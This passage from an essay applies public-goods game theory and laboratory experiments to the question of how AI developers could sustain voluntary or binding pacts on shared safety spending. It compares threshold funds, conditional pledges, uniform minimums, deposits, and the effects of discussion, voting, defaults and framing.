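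Each firm must also be able to see what the others do. If the others notice cheating only after two years, the cheater collects 26 twice before its payoff drops to 10, and the required *w* rises from 0.375 to about 0.61. With a four-year delay, it rises to about 0.78. If outsiders can't check a firm's safety budget, cheating could go unnoticed for at least that long.

Meeting these conditions makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. In Anderson and colleagues' version with the die, a weight of one third would have been enough to sustain full contributions, and the chance of another round was five in six, yet students gave only a little over half their tokens. Other comparisons of fixed and random endings found smaller benefits from the random ending. *An experimental study of finitely and infinitely repeated linear public goods games* (Lugovskyy, Puzzello and colleagues, 2017)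 found no significant difference across all rounds and groups, although groups of four gave more on average when the ending was random.

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) combined data from 15 papers on two-player games with a similar dilemma, covering 2,415 participants. By their seventh game, when participants had some experience, 49% opened by cooperating if the weight on the future was high enough to sustain cooperation, compared with 14% if it was too low. In the first game, before the kind of practice that AI developers will not get, the figures were much closer, at 51% and 34%.

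One reason for the shortfall is that players don't know whether the others will cooperate, and cooperating alone is expensive. Suppose a developer thinks its four rivals are equally likely to all follow the grim trigger or all keep their money. Under Dal Bó and Fréchette's formula for this kind of doubt, the required *w* is then about 0.55 instead of 0.375. A convincing meeting could reduce the doubt and lower the required *w*, so talk is useful even if firms keep their promises only for fear of losing future cooperation.

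The grim trigger is also a crude punishment. If one developer cheats, the other four must stop paying for shared safety work, which cuts their payoffs from 20 to 10 and leaves the public less protected. They would be tempted to forgive the offender and resume cooperation, and a firm that expected forgiveness would have less reason to comply. A penalty that fell only on the offender would avoid this problem, but the developers would have to agree in advance on who would impose it.

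## The case for joining freely and being bound afterwards

Developers could agree on penalties when they sign a pact, before anybody has cheated and while each still wants the others to join. Any firm may refuse to sign, but a firm that signs must lose more by breaking the pact than by keeping it. Supporters hope this would avoid both waiting for legislation and relying on goodwill.

### A fund that needs enough contributors

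Suppose the five developers agree that their joint fund will open only if it collects all 50 units, and that otherwise every firm gets its money back. This rule is called a provision point with a refund. A firm that withholds its 10 units stops the fund from opening, so its payoff falls from 20 to 10. In the ordinary game, withholding raises its payoff from 20 to 26.

If the fund needs only 40 units, one firm can still free-ride. Four firms fill the fund and end with 16 each, while the fifth keeps its money and ends with 26.

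| Other firms that give all 10 units | Fund needs 50: keep / give | Fund needs 40: keep / give |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| 3 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 16 |
| 4 | 10 / 20 | 26 / 20 |

When the fund needs 50 units, a firm can't lose by contributing, whatever the others do. When it needs 40, a firm gains by contributing only if it thinks exactly three rivals are more likely to give than all four. Two firms may each hold back, hoping the other four will fill the fund, and then it fails. The firms could avoid this by giving 8 units each, which fills the fund exactly and leaves each of them with 18. No firm would then gain by giving less, but the rule doesn't specify an equal split.

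It is also stable in both cases for no firm to give, because a firm that contributes alone gets a refund and still ends with 10. Talk could get the firms out of this outcome. When the fund needs all 50 units, a promise to contribute is self-committing in Farrell and Rabin's sense, since a firm whose rivals believe the promise does best by keeping it. A firm that secretly plans to keep its money gains nothing by lying, because the fund will fail without its contribution. Cheap talk could therefore be enough even for selfish firms.

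Experiments with thresholds have had mixed results. In Messer and colleagues' levy experiment, a 70% threshold with refunds kept contributions at about 80%. But *The hidden costs of imposing minimum contributions to a global public good* (Abraham, Glejtková and Krčál, 2025) describes a 2008 experiment by Milinski and co-authors in which groups could protect their savings by reaching an investment goal. Even when failure carried a 90% risk of losing everything, only five of ten groups reached the goal.

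Developers also have to believe that the threshold will be enforced. If four developers pay 10 units each and the fifth pays 8, the fund holds 48 and misses the threshold. The four would each end with 19.2 if the money were spent anyway, but with only 10 if they took their refunds. They would therefore want to waive the rule, and a firm that expects this has a reason to underpay. Ongoing research has no natural threshold, so the developers would have to invent one and give the money to somebody who would refuse to waive it.

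### Pledges that depend on other pledges

A developer could also write its own condition, such as "we will give 4 units if the other four give at least 16 between them". Oechssler (2026), in *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments*, proposes a procedure for combining such pledges. Each player submits two pledges, and a program looks for a set of contributions that satisfies at least one from each player. If it finds several sets, it chooses one at random. If it finds none, all players do what they would have done without a deal. The program then replaces all the pledges with ones that match the outcome and reports them to the players before the next round.

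In the five-firm example, suppose the firms currently give nothing. Each submits one pledge to keep giving nothing and another to give 4 if the other four give 16 in total. When the program picks the second pledge, each firm ends with 14 instead of 10. The next year, each firm keeps its pledge to give 4 and adds an offer to give 10 if the others give 40 in total. When the program picks that offer, each firm ends with 20. Oechssler asks for two pledges so that a firm can try a more ambitious one and fall back on the old one if the others don't match it.

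If one firm withdrew both pledges and offered nothing, its rivals' conditions would fail and every contribution would drop to zero. That firm would also end with 10, so it has a reason to stay in. Repeated dealings can produce the same threat, but here the response is automatic, so the other firms don't have to notice the cheating and decide what to do about it.

Oechssler proves that the process eventually reaches an outcome that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off. The players needn't know how much the others value the public good, but they must treat the latest reported pledges as a forecast of the next round and avoid any pledge that could leave them worse off than they already are.

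The theorem's guarantee still allows one firm to free-ride permanently if the other four settle for 16 each. When four developers give everything and the fifth gives nothing, the fifth has 26, and nobody can do better without hurting it. A firm that thought several years ahead might hold out for this outcome, but Oechssler's players are too short-sighted to try. The process may also be slow, and the paper, which Oechssler labels very preliminary, has no new experiment.

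Several experiments have tested simpler versions. Oechssler cites one by Casari and co-authors in which conditional pledges worked in groups of up to 15, three times the number of developers in the example. He also helped organise a fundraiser for Ukraine in which each person chose a number of euros and promised to donate it if at least that many people promised the same amount or more. It raised more than €60,000, though that total doesn't show whether an ordinary appeal would have raised less.

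All this requires that each player can bind itself. A government can do so by passing a law, and Oechssler suggests refundable deposits, contracts or self-executing computer contracts for smaller cases. Some AI developers have published pledges that depend on what their rivals do, but a firm that judges for itself whether its condition has been met can easily decide that its rivals have fallen short.

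### Bargaining over a single number

The developers could simplify the negotiation by choosing one number for everybody, such as the share of computing time each must spend on common tests. Each firm proposes a minimum, and the lowest proposal binds them all.

This rule gives even a selfish firm a reason to propose a high number, and no firm has to give more than it proposed. Suppose four of the five firms propose 10 units and the fifth proposes 6. Everyone gives 6 and ends with 16. If the fifth firm raises its proposal to 10, it gives 4 more units, but so do the other four, and it ends with 20. If a rival had proposed only 3, the fifth firm would lose nothing by proposing 10, because it would give only 3.

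Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, tested the lowest-proposal rule against two alternatives. Students in groups of four, with different amounts of money and different returns from the group project, first chose whether to join a negotiation. Those who joined had three minutes to exchange proposals. In some groups, each player then committed only to their own amount. In others, the players had to agree unanimously on a list of separate amounts for each player. The rest used the lowest-proposal rule. The researchers enforced the commitments in only some sessions.

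| What the players negotiated | Investment with enforcement | Investment without enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Each player's own amount | 45% | 34% |
| A list of separate amounts | 48% | 34% |
| One minimum for everybody | 83% | 52% |

The percentages are investment relative to the level that was best for the group. The list did badly because only 43% of those negotiations ended in agreement, although the agreements players reached were ambitious. When all four players had the same money and returns, an equal split was the obvious deal, and the list did as well as the single minimum (58% and 57%).

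These results support both halves of the position. Enforcement added 31 percentage points when players negotiated a single minimum, but only 11 when each player chose their own amount, so binding people to their promises achieves little if the promises are small. A single minimum without enforcement also did better than individual promises with enforcement. But enforcement still matters, because without it players pledged 78% of the best level on average and invested 52%.

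A pact can bind only the firms that join it. Suppose three of the five developers join and bind one another to give everything. Each member ends with 12 and each outsider with 22. The three stay because if one left, the other two would end with only 8 each by still giving everything, so they would stop contributing and the firm that left would end with 10. A fourth firm would not join, because joining would cut its payoff from 22 to 16. Purely selfish firms would therefore form a pact of three, and the fund would get 30 of the possible 50 units.

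The students were more willing to join than you might expect from this kind of calculation. In the enforced sessions, 82% joined the talks over a single minimum, almost the same share as for the talks over individual amounts, where members had to accept less. Developers could also agree that the pact takes effect only if all five sign, so a firm that refuses ends with 10 instead of 20. However, that gives every firm a veto, and four willing developers would be tempted to go ahead without the fifth.

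A minimum that is too low can reduce spending. Abraham and colleagues let participants spend laboratory money on carbon offsets, first freely and then with a compulsory minimum. A minimum of 10% of their money reduced total spending because people who had been giving more cut back, while a minimum of 30% increased it. Letting participants vote on the minimum made no material difference. The offsets brought the other participants no money, but Abraham and colleagues cite a similar result from an ordinary contribution game, in which a minimum of 35% raised contributions and one of 10% did not. Under the lowest-proposal rule, the least willing member sets the minimum, so if one developer proposes a single unit, the pact's minimum is 10%.

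Developers could agree to start with low safety spending and raise it every year, never lowering it. The Paris climate agreement contains a ratchet of this kind. Gallier and Sturm (2020), in *The Ratchet Effect in Social Dilemmas*, found that participants facing a ratchet gave less at first, because a generous start would commit them to generosity later even if others free-rode. Contributions then rose, but not by enough to make up for the low start.

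Alt, Gallier and colleagues (2022), in *Collective minimum contributions to counteract the ratchet effect*, tried to improve the ratchet by adding an agreed minimum, again set by the lowest proposal. They scored cooperation from 0 (what selfish players would give) to 100 (what was best for the group). Groups with only the ratchet averaged 24.5. Adding a binding minimum doubled the average to 49.3, while a non-binding one produced about 34, which was not reliably better than the ratchet alone.

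The non-binding minimum had looked promising at first. The students played five separate games, and in the first one groups with a non-binding minimum scored 48.6, slightly above the 41.9 of groups with a binding one. By the fifth game the non-binding groups had dropped to about 30, and their members were giving less than the minimum they had just agreed, while the binding groups had climbed to 54.8. A pact among developers could likewise look healthy in its first year and tell observers little about its fifth. (The binding minimum with a ratchet beat groups that had neither rule by 11 points, a difference of only borderline significance.)

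Smaller steps may be a better way to build up contributions. In *More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not*, Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm (2024) gave students 100 tokens a round. Some made one decision about the whole sum, while others made five decisions and saw after each one what their group had given. Average contributions were 31.5 tokens with one decision and 59.5 with five. Adding a ratchet made no significant difference in either version.

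A student who makes five small decisions risks little on the first and can stop if the others give nothing. A developer could get the same protection by contributing computing time monthly instead of pledging it for the year. The students got this improvement without penalties, so it supports purely voluntary cooperation as much as it supports binding members. Contributions still fell from 68 tokens in the first round to 52 in the fifth.

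### Pledges with penalties in an AI race

The contribution game leaves out the advantage of finishing first. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models two teams racing for a prize *B*, such as dominance of a market. In each round, a team can take safety precautions at a cost *c*, or skip them and move *s* times as fast. The teams also share a smaller income *b* every round in proportion to their speeds. A safe team needs *T* rounds to finish. A team that skips precautions throughout has a probability *p* of losing everything it has earned in a disaster.

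The table gives a team's average payoff per round, using values from the paper (*b* = 4, *c* = 1, *s* = 1.5, *T* = 100 and *B* = 10,000) and a 60% risk of disaster.

| This team | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | *B*/2*T* + *b*/2 − *c* = 51 | *b*/(*s* + 1) − *c* = 0.6 |
| Always unsafe | (1 − *p*)(*sB*/*T* + *sb*/(*s* + 1)) = 61 | (1 − *p*)(*sB*/2*T* + *b*/2) = 30.8 |

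A team earns more by skipping precautions whatever its rival does, yet two safe teams earn 51 each and two unsafe teams about 31. When the prize is large, this conflict arises if *p* lies between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), or between 33% and 78% in the example. At lower risk, the teams themselves do better if both skip precautions. At higher risk, safety spreads without any help. (The teams in the model don't calculate any of this. They belong to a population in which teams tend to copy others that earn more.)

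The threat to stop cooperating, which can sustain contributions in an endlessly repeated game, does not work here. Han and colleagues added teams that start out safe and then copy their rival's last move, but these teams made no difference. One likely reason is that an unsafe team gains a head start in the first round, and the race ends before its rival can punish it.

Penalties can work, but penalising every unsafe team also stops the low-risk projects that are worthwhile in the model. A regulator could spare those projects only if it knew the risk in advance. In a 2021 sequel, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues therefore penalise only teams that have promised to be safe. Two teams can make a pact before they race, which takes effect only if both agree. Some teams pledge and keep their word, and some of these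 also accept a loss to slow down a partner that cheats. Other teams pledge and cheat. The rest refuse to pledge and say openly that they will do as they like.

Teams that pledge sincerely take precautions only if their partner has also pledged. If the partner refuses, they race unsafely, so it cannot exploit them. Two sincere teams earn 51 each, minus the cost of arranging the pact, while two refusers earn 77 × (1 − *p*) each, or about 31 at a 60% risk. If that cost is small, sincere pledging therefore does better than refusal whenever *p* is above roughly one third, which includes every risk level at which the teams face a dilemma. Below one third, refusal does better, and the low-risk projects go ahead without a penalty.

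Cheats are harder to deal with. Suppose a penalty slows a cheat from 1.5 steps a round to 0.5. The honest team still wins the race if imposing the penalty slows it from 1 step to 0.7, but if imposing it slows the team by a full step, the team stops and the cheat wins. Han and colleagues accordingly found that some cheats survived when imposing penalties greatly slowed the team that imposed them. Honest teams may also leave the punishing to others, as in the contribution game. An outside institution that imposes the penalty avoids both problems, and it produced similar results in the simulations.

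The penalties in this example are severe, cutting a cheat's speed by two thirds. The 2020 paper suggests that teams could slow an unsafe rival by reporting it to the authorities and the media or by refusing to collaborate with it. Bad publicity seems unlikely to slow a leading AI developer that much.

The model also understates the harm that teams refusing to pledge could do, because it assumes that a disaster harms only the team that took the risk. If an accident also hurt customers or bystanders, some projects that look worthwhile in the model would do more harm than good, and teams could still pursue them by staying outside the pact. Han and colleagues did not test any of this on people. They cite experiments in which commitments increased cooperation, but everyone in those experiments knew which behaviour was best for the group, and people in an AI race may not.

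### Who holds the deposit

Somebody must still hold the refundable money, carry out the conditional pledges or impose the penalty, so sceptics can say that each of these arrangements reintroduces enforcement. In the two experiments with binding minimums, software prevented players from giving less than they had promised. Developers would need an equivalent safeguard.

Supporters agree with the sceptics that a promise needs to be enforceable, but they don't think a government has to impose it. Han and colleagues argue that ordinary contracts could secure a safety agreement. Companies are better placed than countries to make such agreements binding. Courts already enforce contracts between companies, whereas Alt and colleagues concede that binding minimums are hardly feasible among sovereign states.

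The simplest penalty would be a deposit that a firm forfeits if it is caught cheating. In the five-firm example, a firm gains 6 units by cheating, so a deposit of more than 6 would make it better off keeping its word, provided an auditor always catches cheating. If the auditor catches it half the time, the deposit must be more than 12 units, and if a quarter of the time, more than 24, which is over twice what the firm had promised to contribute. Poor monitoring could make the deposit so large that no firm would sign.

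A bank can hold a deposit, but somebody has to decide whether the firm has earned it back. That is easy if the firm owes cash to a joint fund, but much harder if it owes 10 units of its own safety research, because the firm knows its costs better than any auditor and could relabel work it would have done anyway. This is a reason to base pacts on contributions that an outsider can count, such as money paid into a fund or computing time delivered to a shared laboratory.

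A deposit can't deter a firm that refuses to pay it. For climate policy, Schmidt and Ockenfels support the economist William Nordhaus's proposal that a few major economies start a club and then draw in other countries with border taxes and financial help. Founding developers could do something similar by sharing test results only with members, or by persuading large customers to buy only from them. Stronger pressure would probably bring in more firms, but a developer that joins to avoid losing its biggest customers is not joining very freely.

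## Which ingredient does the work: the talk, the vote or the default

Messer and Zarghamee reported contributions of 94% in groups that had a discussion, a vote and a default of contributing. Kroll and colleagues also let groups hold a non-binding vote, but those groups gave only 23% in the last round. If discussion, a vote and a default together reliably produced 94%, developers would hardly need deposits and auditors. The table compares the two experiments.

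| Feature | Ended at 94% | Ended at 23% |
|---|---|---|
| Open discussion | Yes | No |
| Default | Contribute | Keep |
| Question on the ballot | Whether to have a group account | How much each member should give |
| Group size | 7 | 5 |
| Marginal return | 0.21 | 0.4 |
| Last round with none of the devices | 18% | 13% |

(The ballot question in the 94% column comes from the later version of that experiment.)

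The payoffs can't explain the gap, because they made cooperation harder in the experiment that ended at 94%. A student there lost 79% of every dollar she contributed, compared with 60% in the other experiment. Her dollar produced $1.50 for the group, while each token in the other experiment produced two. Differences between the students probably don't explain the gap either, since groups with none of the devices ended at similar levels in both experiments.

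That leaves the discussion, the default and the ballot question. Many experiments have tested discussion alone, and Kroll and colleagues tested a vote alone. Messer and colleagues varied the default in their levy experiment while letting everyone talk. Evidence on the ballot question is only indirect.

The voters in Kroll and colleagues' experiment had also just watched contributions fall for ten rounds, which may have made them distrustful. But the groups with sanctions had seen the same decline and still gave about 80%.

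### Words and numbers

Bochet, Page and Putterman (2006), in *Communication and punishment in voluntary contribution experiments*, compared three ways of communicating. Some groups of four students talked face to face, some typed to one another in an anonymous chat room, and some could exchange only numbers. Each student had 10 experimental dollars a round for ten rounds, with a marginal return of 0.4. Contributions came close to 100% with face-to-face talk and were almost as high in the chat room. Exchanging only numbers did not change contributions on average.

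The groups that talked had no vote, so discussion alone can apparently do about as well as all three devices together. The chat room result suggests developers could hold much of the discussion in writing. But Bochet and Putterman describe a 2003 experiment by Brosig, Ockenfels and Weimann in which a video conference worked almost as well as a meeting, while an audio link between isolated players did worse. They suspect the isolation caused the worse result.

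The students who exchanged numbers could revise their own for up to 90 seconds after seeing what the others had typed. Those who announced more tended to give more, but some students exaggerated, which is why the numbers helped some groups and hurt others. For each dollar that a group's members fell short of their announcements in the first four rounds, average contributions in the next five were about 95 cents lower. The exaggeration may not have caused all of that difference, because selfish students would probably both exaggerate early and give little later.

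Bochet and Putterman suspected that the numbers failed because they lacked the moral weight of a promise, so they added ready-made promises. These helped only in groups whose members could also punish one another.

The instructions may have weakened those promises. In every session, some students chuckled or raised their eyebrows when they heard that the computer would let them contribute a different amount than they had promised. The researchers estimate that, where punishment was possible, breaking a promise added about 4 experimental dollars to the punishment a student received for contributing little.

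Group members can do much more in a conversation than by sending a number or a ready-made promise. Someone who understands the game can explain it to the others and propose a plan, and members can appeal to fairness or judge whether the others seem trustworthy.

### A single message from one member

Koukoumelis, Levati and Weisser (2009), in *Leading by Words*, let only one member of each group of four communicate. That person, chosen at random, had up to four minutes to write to the other three, who couldn't reply. The game again lasted ten rounds and had a marginal return of 0.4.

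Groups without a message gave 57% of their money in the first round and 19% in the last. Groups that received one message before the first round began at 90% and still gave 83% in round nine. Letting the writer send a new message before every round made no significant difference.

After a single message, ten of the 18 groups gave everything in each of the first nine rounds, but only five of those ten did so in the tenth and last. Some students had evidently been contributing to keep the others contributing. That can't fully explain why the message raised contributions, though, because a message also raised them from 28% to 58% in a separate one-round experiment.

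Only two of the opening messages contained a promise. Most writers proposed a specific contribution and urged everybody to match it. The groups that cooperated best after a single message had usually also read a calculation of what each member would earn. The three recipients in each group had promised nothing, but most contributed anyway. These findings count against Hoenow and Pourviseh's view that commitments are the most influential part of a discussion.

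The message also did much better than Kroll and colleagues' vote, although the marginal return was the same in both and a majority in favour of full contribution should have been more reassuring than one stranger's message. One likely reason is that the voters saw only a number, with no argument for it or appeal to stick to it. Researchers could test this by letting each member attach a short explanation to a proposal.

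One writer gave less than their message had suggested. The group recovered and gave everything for three rounds, but contributions dropped sharply when the writer did it again. A leading developer that urged its rivals to spend more than it spent itself could similarly lead them to spend less.

*Leading by Words* may also overstate how much a message would help developers cooperate. The player who wrote the message was a random member with the same payoffs as everyone else, whereas firms may suspect that a rival's proposal is designed to slow them down. Unequal resources need not be an obstacle, since *A voluntary contribution experiment with one-way communication and income heterogeneity* (2010) found that a one-way message still helped when players had different incomes.

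Discussion doesn't always have such lasting effects. In the levy experiment, the 20 producers who talked first and then gave voluntarily were giving only 15% by the eleventh round. Cooperation may be harder to sustain in a group of 20 than in a group of four. The producers also saw only the group's total, while the students in the message experiment saw a list of individual contributions after every round. Five developers would be a small group, but their contributions could also fall if their fund published only its total.

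It is also unclear how often developers would have to meet. Koukoumelis and colleagues cite some experiments in which one opening discussion had a lasting effect and others in which cooperation declined when players had fewer chances to talk.

### What a vote adds

A vote may be more useful for choosing a rule with penalties than for recommending a contribution. Kroll and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment by Feld and Tyran on a fine for tax evasion. Players complied more when a majority of them had voted for the fine than when the experimenters imposed one.

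Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman found in a 2010 experiment that players cooperated more under a rule they had chosen than when a computer imposed the same rule. They designed the experiment to rule out the possibility that groups that vote for a fine cooperate more because they contain more honest people to begin with.

The rules in both experiments changed the payoffs, so these results don't show that people will obey a rule with no penalty just because they chose it. The students in Kroll and colleagues' study repeatedly chose full contribution, and most then ignored it. The two sets of results are compatible if choosing a rule makes people more willing to follow it, but not willing enough to give up 60% of each token they contribute.

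Developers could also vote on who may be punished. Bochet and Putterman report that when players could punish anybody, about 20% of the punishment fell on high contributors. They also report that when players in an experiment by Ertan, Page and Putterman voted on which kinds of punishment to allow, earnings rose under rules that permitted punishment only of low contributors. A pact could likewise allow penalties only against a firm that had paid less than its agreed share.

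Another kind of vote lets contributors cancel a project after seeing what everyone has offered. Fischer and Nicklisch (2006), in *Ex interim voting*, tested this with groups of five students and a marginal return of 0.4. Students chose their contributions, saw what the others had chosen, and then voted on whether the project should go ahead. If the vote failed, they got their money back minus a small fee. Some groups required a majority and others unanimity. In a third version, the project went ahead whatever the result of the vote.

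The voting rule matters because free-riders also have votes. If two of the five developers offer 10 units each and the other three offer nothing, carrying out the project would leave the contributors with 8 units each and the free-riders with 18. The three free-riders could approve it by majority vote, but under unanimity either contributor could block it, leaving both contributors with 9.5 units after a half-unit fee.

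Contributions were highest under unanimity, and very large contributions remained common to the end. Majority voting did no better than a vote with no effect. But unanimity blocked so many projects that groups earned less on average with it than under the other two rules, although the differences were statistically significant only in some of the later rounds.

Some students also seem to have blocked projects that would have benefited them. If four developers offer 10 units each and the fifth offers nothing, each contributor ends up with 16 units if the project goes ahead and 9.5 if somebody blocks it. Yet under unanimity, students who had given more than their share were more likely to vote no, even after Fischer and Nicklisch allowed for which outcome would pay them more. A developer might veto a worthwhile testing fund because a free-riding rival would gain more from it.

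Unanimity would therefore suit a pact in which the firms can talk before they vote. Fischer and Nicklisch recommend it where there is some other way to broker an agreement efficiently, and suggest that a majority rule may otherwise be better. Five developers could discuss a failed project and try again with fairer shares, which the students in the experiment could not do.

### How long a default lasts

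The levy experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of the default. The default still added about 36 percentage points in the eleventh round. By then, contributions had fallen to about half even with the automatic levy, so the default's effect held up better than cooperation did.

The experiment was modelled on the American Egg Board, which let producers reclaim their levy each month. The board collected 90.7% of the possible money in its first year and 49.0% after 11 years. Messer and colleagues report that the producers then voted to make the levy compulsory.

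The default in the levy experiment determined what students had to do to move the money, as well as where it started. To get a refund, they had to sign a request, which some may have found embarrassing even though it was confidential. Where students had to volunteer the money instead, the effort of writing a message discouraged contributions. In the experiment that ended at 94%, the default only determined which account each dollar began in, so it may have had a smaller effect.

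Messer and colleagues also cite the strong effect of defaults on pension saving and organ donation. Those examples may overstate how well a default would work in a safety pact, because people can accept a pension default once and never revisit it. The students had to decide again every round, and a finance department would have to decide again in every budget.

The effect of a default is also hard to measure where talk already works. If a conversation brings cooperation in a group of four close to 100%, a default can add almost nothing. It could matter much more after the conversation's effect has worn off, as it did among the 20 producers.

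### The three devices in a developers' pact

When developers talk, they could copy the successful messages. One firm would propose a figure, such as 5% of each firm's computing time for shared tests, show what every firm would gain, and ask the others to match it.

The ballot should state the whole rule, including what happens to a firm that pays less than its share. A vote only on whether to have a joint fund could show shared support, but free-riders would vote yes too, so developers shouldn't count on it to raise contributions.

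To make contributing the default, the fund could collect each firm's contribution automatically every quarter and return it only if the firm sends a signed request. Unlike in the levy experiment, the developers could also show each request to the other members, so that they would know when a firm took its money back.

To separate the effects of talk, voting and the default, an experiment would need to test all eight combinations of talk or no talk, vote or no vote, and a default of contributing or keeping. The players would have to be similar and face the same payoffs in each combination. With 20 groups of five per combination, as many groups as Fischer and Nicklisch had for each of their voting rules, the experiment would need 800 people.

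Such an experiment could still make the vote and the default look useless if talk alone brought every group close to 100%. To avoid this, the researchers would need to make cooperation harder, for example by allowing only one discussion at the start of 20 rounds and showing players only the group total. They could also replace two members of each group halfway through with people who missed the discussion, just as a new finance chief might inherit a predecessor's promise. Comparing the groups after the newcomers arrived would show whether a default of contributing can preserve cooperation among people who never agreed to it.

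## Whether the results hold when free-riding harms the others

When one of the five developers in the earlier example keeps its 10 units instead of contributing them, it gains 6 and each of its four rivals loses 4. The firm could describe this as no longer contributing to a shared fund, while its rivals could call it harming them to save money. The payoffs are the same under either description, so a purely selfish firm would ignore the difference. People in experiments sometimes respond to how the choice is described, but most of the evidence on talk, votes and defaults comes from games that describe contributing as a way to help.

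### The same game described as harm

In *Context effects in a negative externality experiment*, Messer, Suter and Yan (2010) ran the later version of the business students' game, which described keeping money as a cost to the other players. Their 252 participants played in groups of seven, and each had one experimental dollar per round. A dollar in the group account paid its owner $1.50. A dollar in the private account paid its owner $2.50 but also cost every member of the group, including the owner, about 21 cents (3/14 of a dollar).

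A player who moves a dollar from the group account to the private one therefore gains $2.50 − $1.50 − $0.21 = $0.79. The six others lose about 21 cents each, or $1.29 together, so the group loses 50 cents overall.

| What happens | Player's own account pays | Loss from money kept private | Player ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives | $1.50 | $0.00 | $1.50 |
| Everyone keeps | $2.50 | $1.50 | $1.00 |
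| Only this player keeps | $2.50 | $0.21 | $2.29 |
| Only one other player keeps | $1.50 | $0.21 | $1.29 |

The last column matches the ordinary game exactly. If a player contributes *g* and the group contributes *G* in total, the player's payoff is

1.5*g* + 2.5(1 − *g*) − (3/14)(7 − *G*) = 1 − *g* + (3/14)*G*

The right-hand side is the formula for the contribution game, with an endowment of 1 and a marginal return of 3/14.

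Some groups talked and then voted on whether to have a group account, and the experimenters varied which account each dollar started in. Talking and voting significantly reduced harmful choices, so they can work even when nobody describes contributing as a gift. They helped most when the money started in the private account, which is surprising because the groups that reached 94% in the 2007 experiment started with their money in the group account.

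The wording may explain the contrast. In the 2007 experiment, students whose money started in the group account still read about the benefits of leaving it there, as the supplement to *A Comment on Framing Effects in Linear Public Good Games* (Cartwright 2016) shows. In the later experiment, they read about the losses that private money caused. Messer and colleagues conclude that, when people can talk, the effect of the default depends on which description they get. One possible reason is that when money starts in the private account and private money hurts people, players can use the discussion to tell those who would otherwise leave their money there that doing so is harmful.

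This interaction between talk and the default is less certain than the benefit of talking and voting, because the 252 participants formed only 36 groups, split among several versions of the game. Still, developers who agreed to treat safety cuts as harm to one another shouldn't assume that making contribution the default would add much to the effect of their discussion.

### What the wording does by itself

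All the groups in that experiment read instructions that described harm, so it can't show whether they would have cooperated more if the instructions had described helping. *Warm-Glow versus Cold-Prickle* (Andreoni, 1994) compared the two descriptions directly, without any talking. Eighty economics students played ten rounds in groups of five, with new groups each round. Each had 60 tokens and a marginal return of 0.5.

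Half of them read that a token in the group account would earn every member half a cent. The other half read that a token in the private account would cost each of the other members half a cent. To make the payoffs the same for both halves, each person in the second half received an automatic 120 cents per round, which is what the other four members would have earned them by putting every token in the group account.

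| Description | First round | Last round | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving helps the others | 47.5% | 20.9% | 33.6% |
| Keeping hurts the others | 27.8% | 1.0% | 16.2% |

By the last round, 90% of the students who had read about harm gave nothing, compared with 42.5% of the others. Confusion probably doesn't explain the gap, because only one of the 80 students failed a test of the incentives afterwards. Students who cared only about how much everyone earned would have behaved the same way under both descriptions. Andreoni concludes that people enjoy doing good (the warm glow) more than they dislike doing harm (the cold prickle).

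This result counts against trying to shame developers into cooperating. Safety advocates often describe corner-cutting as reckless, and in this experiment a description of that kind halved contributions. However, Park's replication, *Warm-Glow vs. Cold-Prickle* (2000), found that the negative wording mostly affected people with individualistic values and had little effect on those with cooperative ones. A safety director and a finance chief might therefore react differently to the same description.

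The effect doesn't always appear. Cartwright and Ramalingam, in *Framing effects in public good games*, note that earlier studies often changed both the wording and where the money started at the same time. They varied the two separately among 188 participants, who played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four with a marginal return of 0.5.

| Where the tokens start | What the instructions emphasise | Average contribution | Players giving nothing |
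|---|---|---|---|
| Private account | Benefit of giving | 39% | 28% |
| Private account | Cost of not giving | 48% | 23% |
| Group account | Benefit of leaving tokens | 36% | 49% |
| Group account | Cost of withdrawing tokens | 35% | 48% |

The wording made no significant difference in either half of the table, and in the top half the gap was in the opposite direction to Andreoni's. Cartwright and Ramalingam suggest that their long, detailed instructions may have weakened people's gut reactions. If so, wording might matter little to developers whose staff would study a pact for months before signing it.

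Their results are more worrying for the default. When tokens started in the group account, so that players contributed by default, total contributions were no higher than when players had to put tokens in themselves. About half the players withdrew everything, roughly twice the share who gave nothing in the other versions. Totals were similar because those who did contribute tended to contribute more.

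The default probably worked better in the levy experiment because students had to sign a request to get their money back, whereas these players chose a number every round regardless of where their tokens started. A default of contributing might have almost no benefit among developers who could reclaim their contributions by changing one cell in a spreadsheet.

The same doubt applies to a fund that needs a minimum total. In *Impulse balance and framing effects in threshold public good games*, Cartwright, Stepanova and Xue report that groups seem more likely to reach the threshold when members give money than when they can take it out. The levy experiment found the reverse, again with a refund that students had to request.

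Wording may also change how well sanctions work. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, after communication, the framing of the contribution was the next best predictor of whether punishment left groups better or worse off.

### When restraint leaves more for a rival

In all these games, a unit contributed has the same effect however much the others give. That is a reasonable simplification for some shared safety work, though a developer's tenth shared test for dangerous abilities probably adds less than its first. The simplification is a poor fit for a race to deploy, because if four developers delay a product, the fifth can take the customers they would have served, so it gains more from rushing than it would if the others rushed too.

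In a common-pool resource game, free-riding harms the other players. The standard example is a fishery, where one boat's restraint leaves more fish for the others, and the boats that fish hardest catch most of those fish. Isaksen, Brekke and Richter (2019), in *Positive framing does not solve the tragedy of the commons*, used a version in which four players each divided 60 tokens between restraint and harvesting. Each token spent on restraint earned 40 points, while each token spent on harvesting earned one point for every token the group had spent on restraint.

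If every player spends 35 tokens on restraint, which is best for the group, each earns 4,900 points. If one player instead harvests with all 60 tokens, that player earns 6,300 and the other three drop to 4,025 each. But if the others spend only 20 tokens each on restraint, a player who harvests with all 60 earns 3,600, less than the 4,000 from also spending 20. So a selfish player has most to gain from cheating when everyone else is cooperating.

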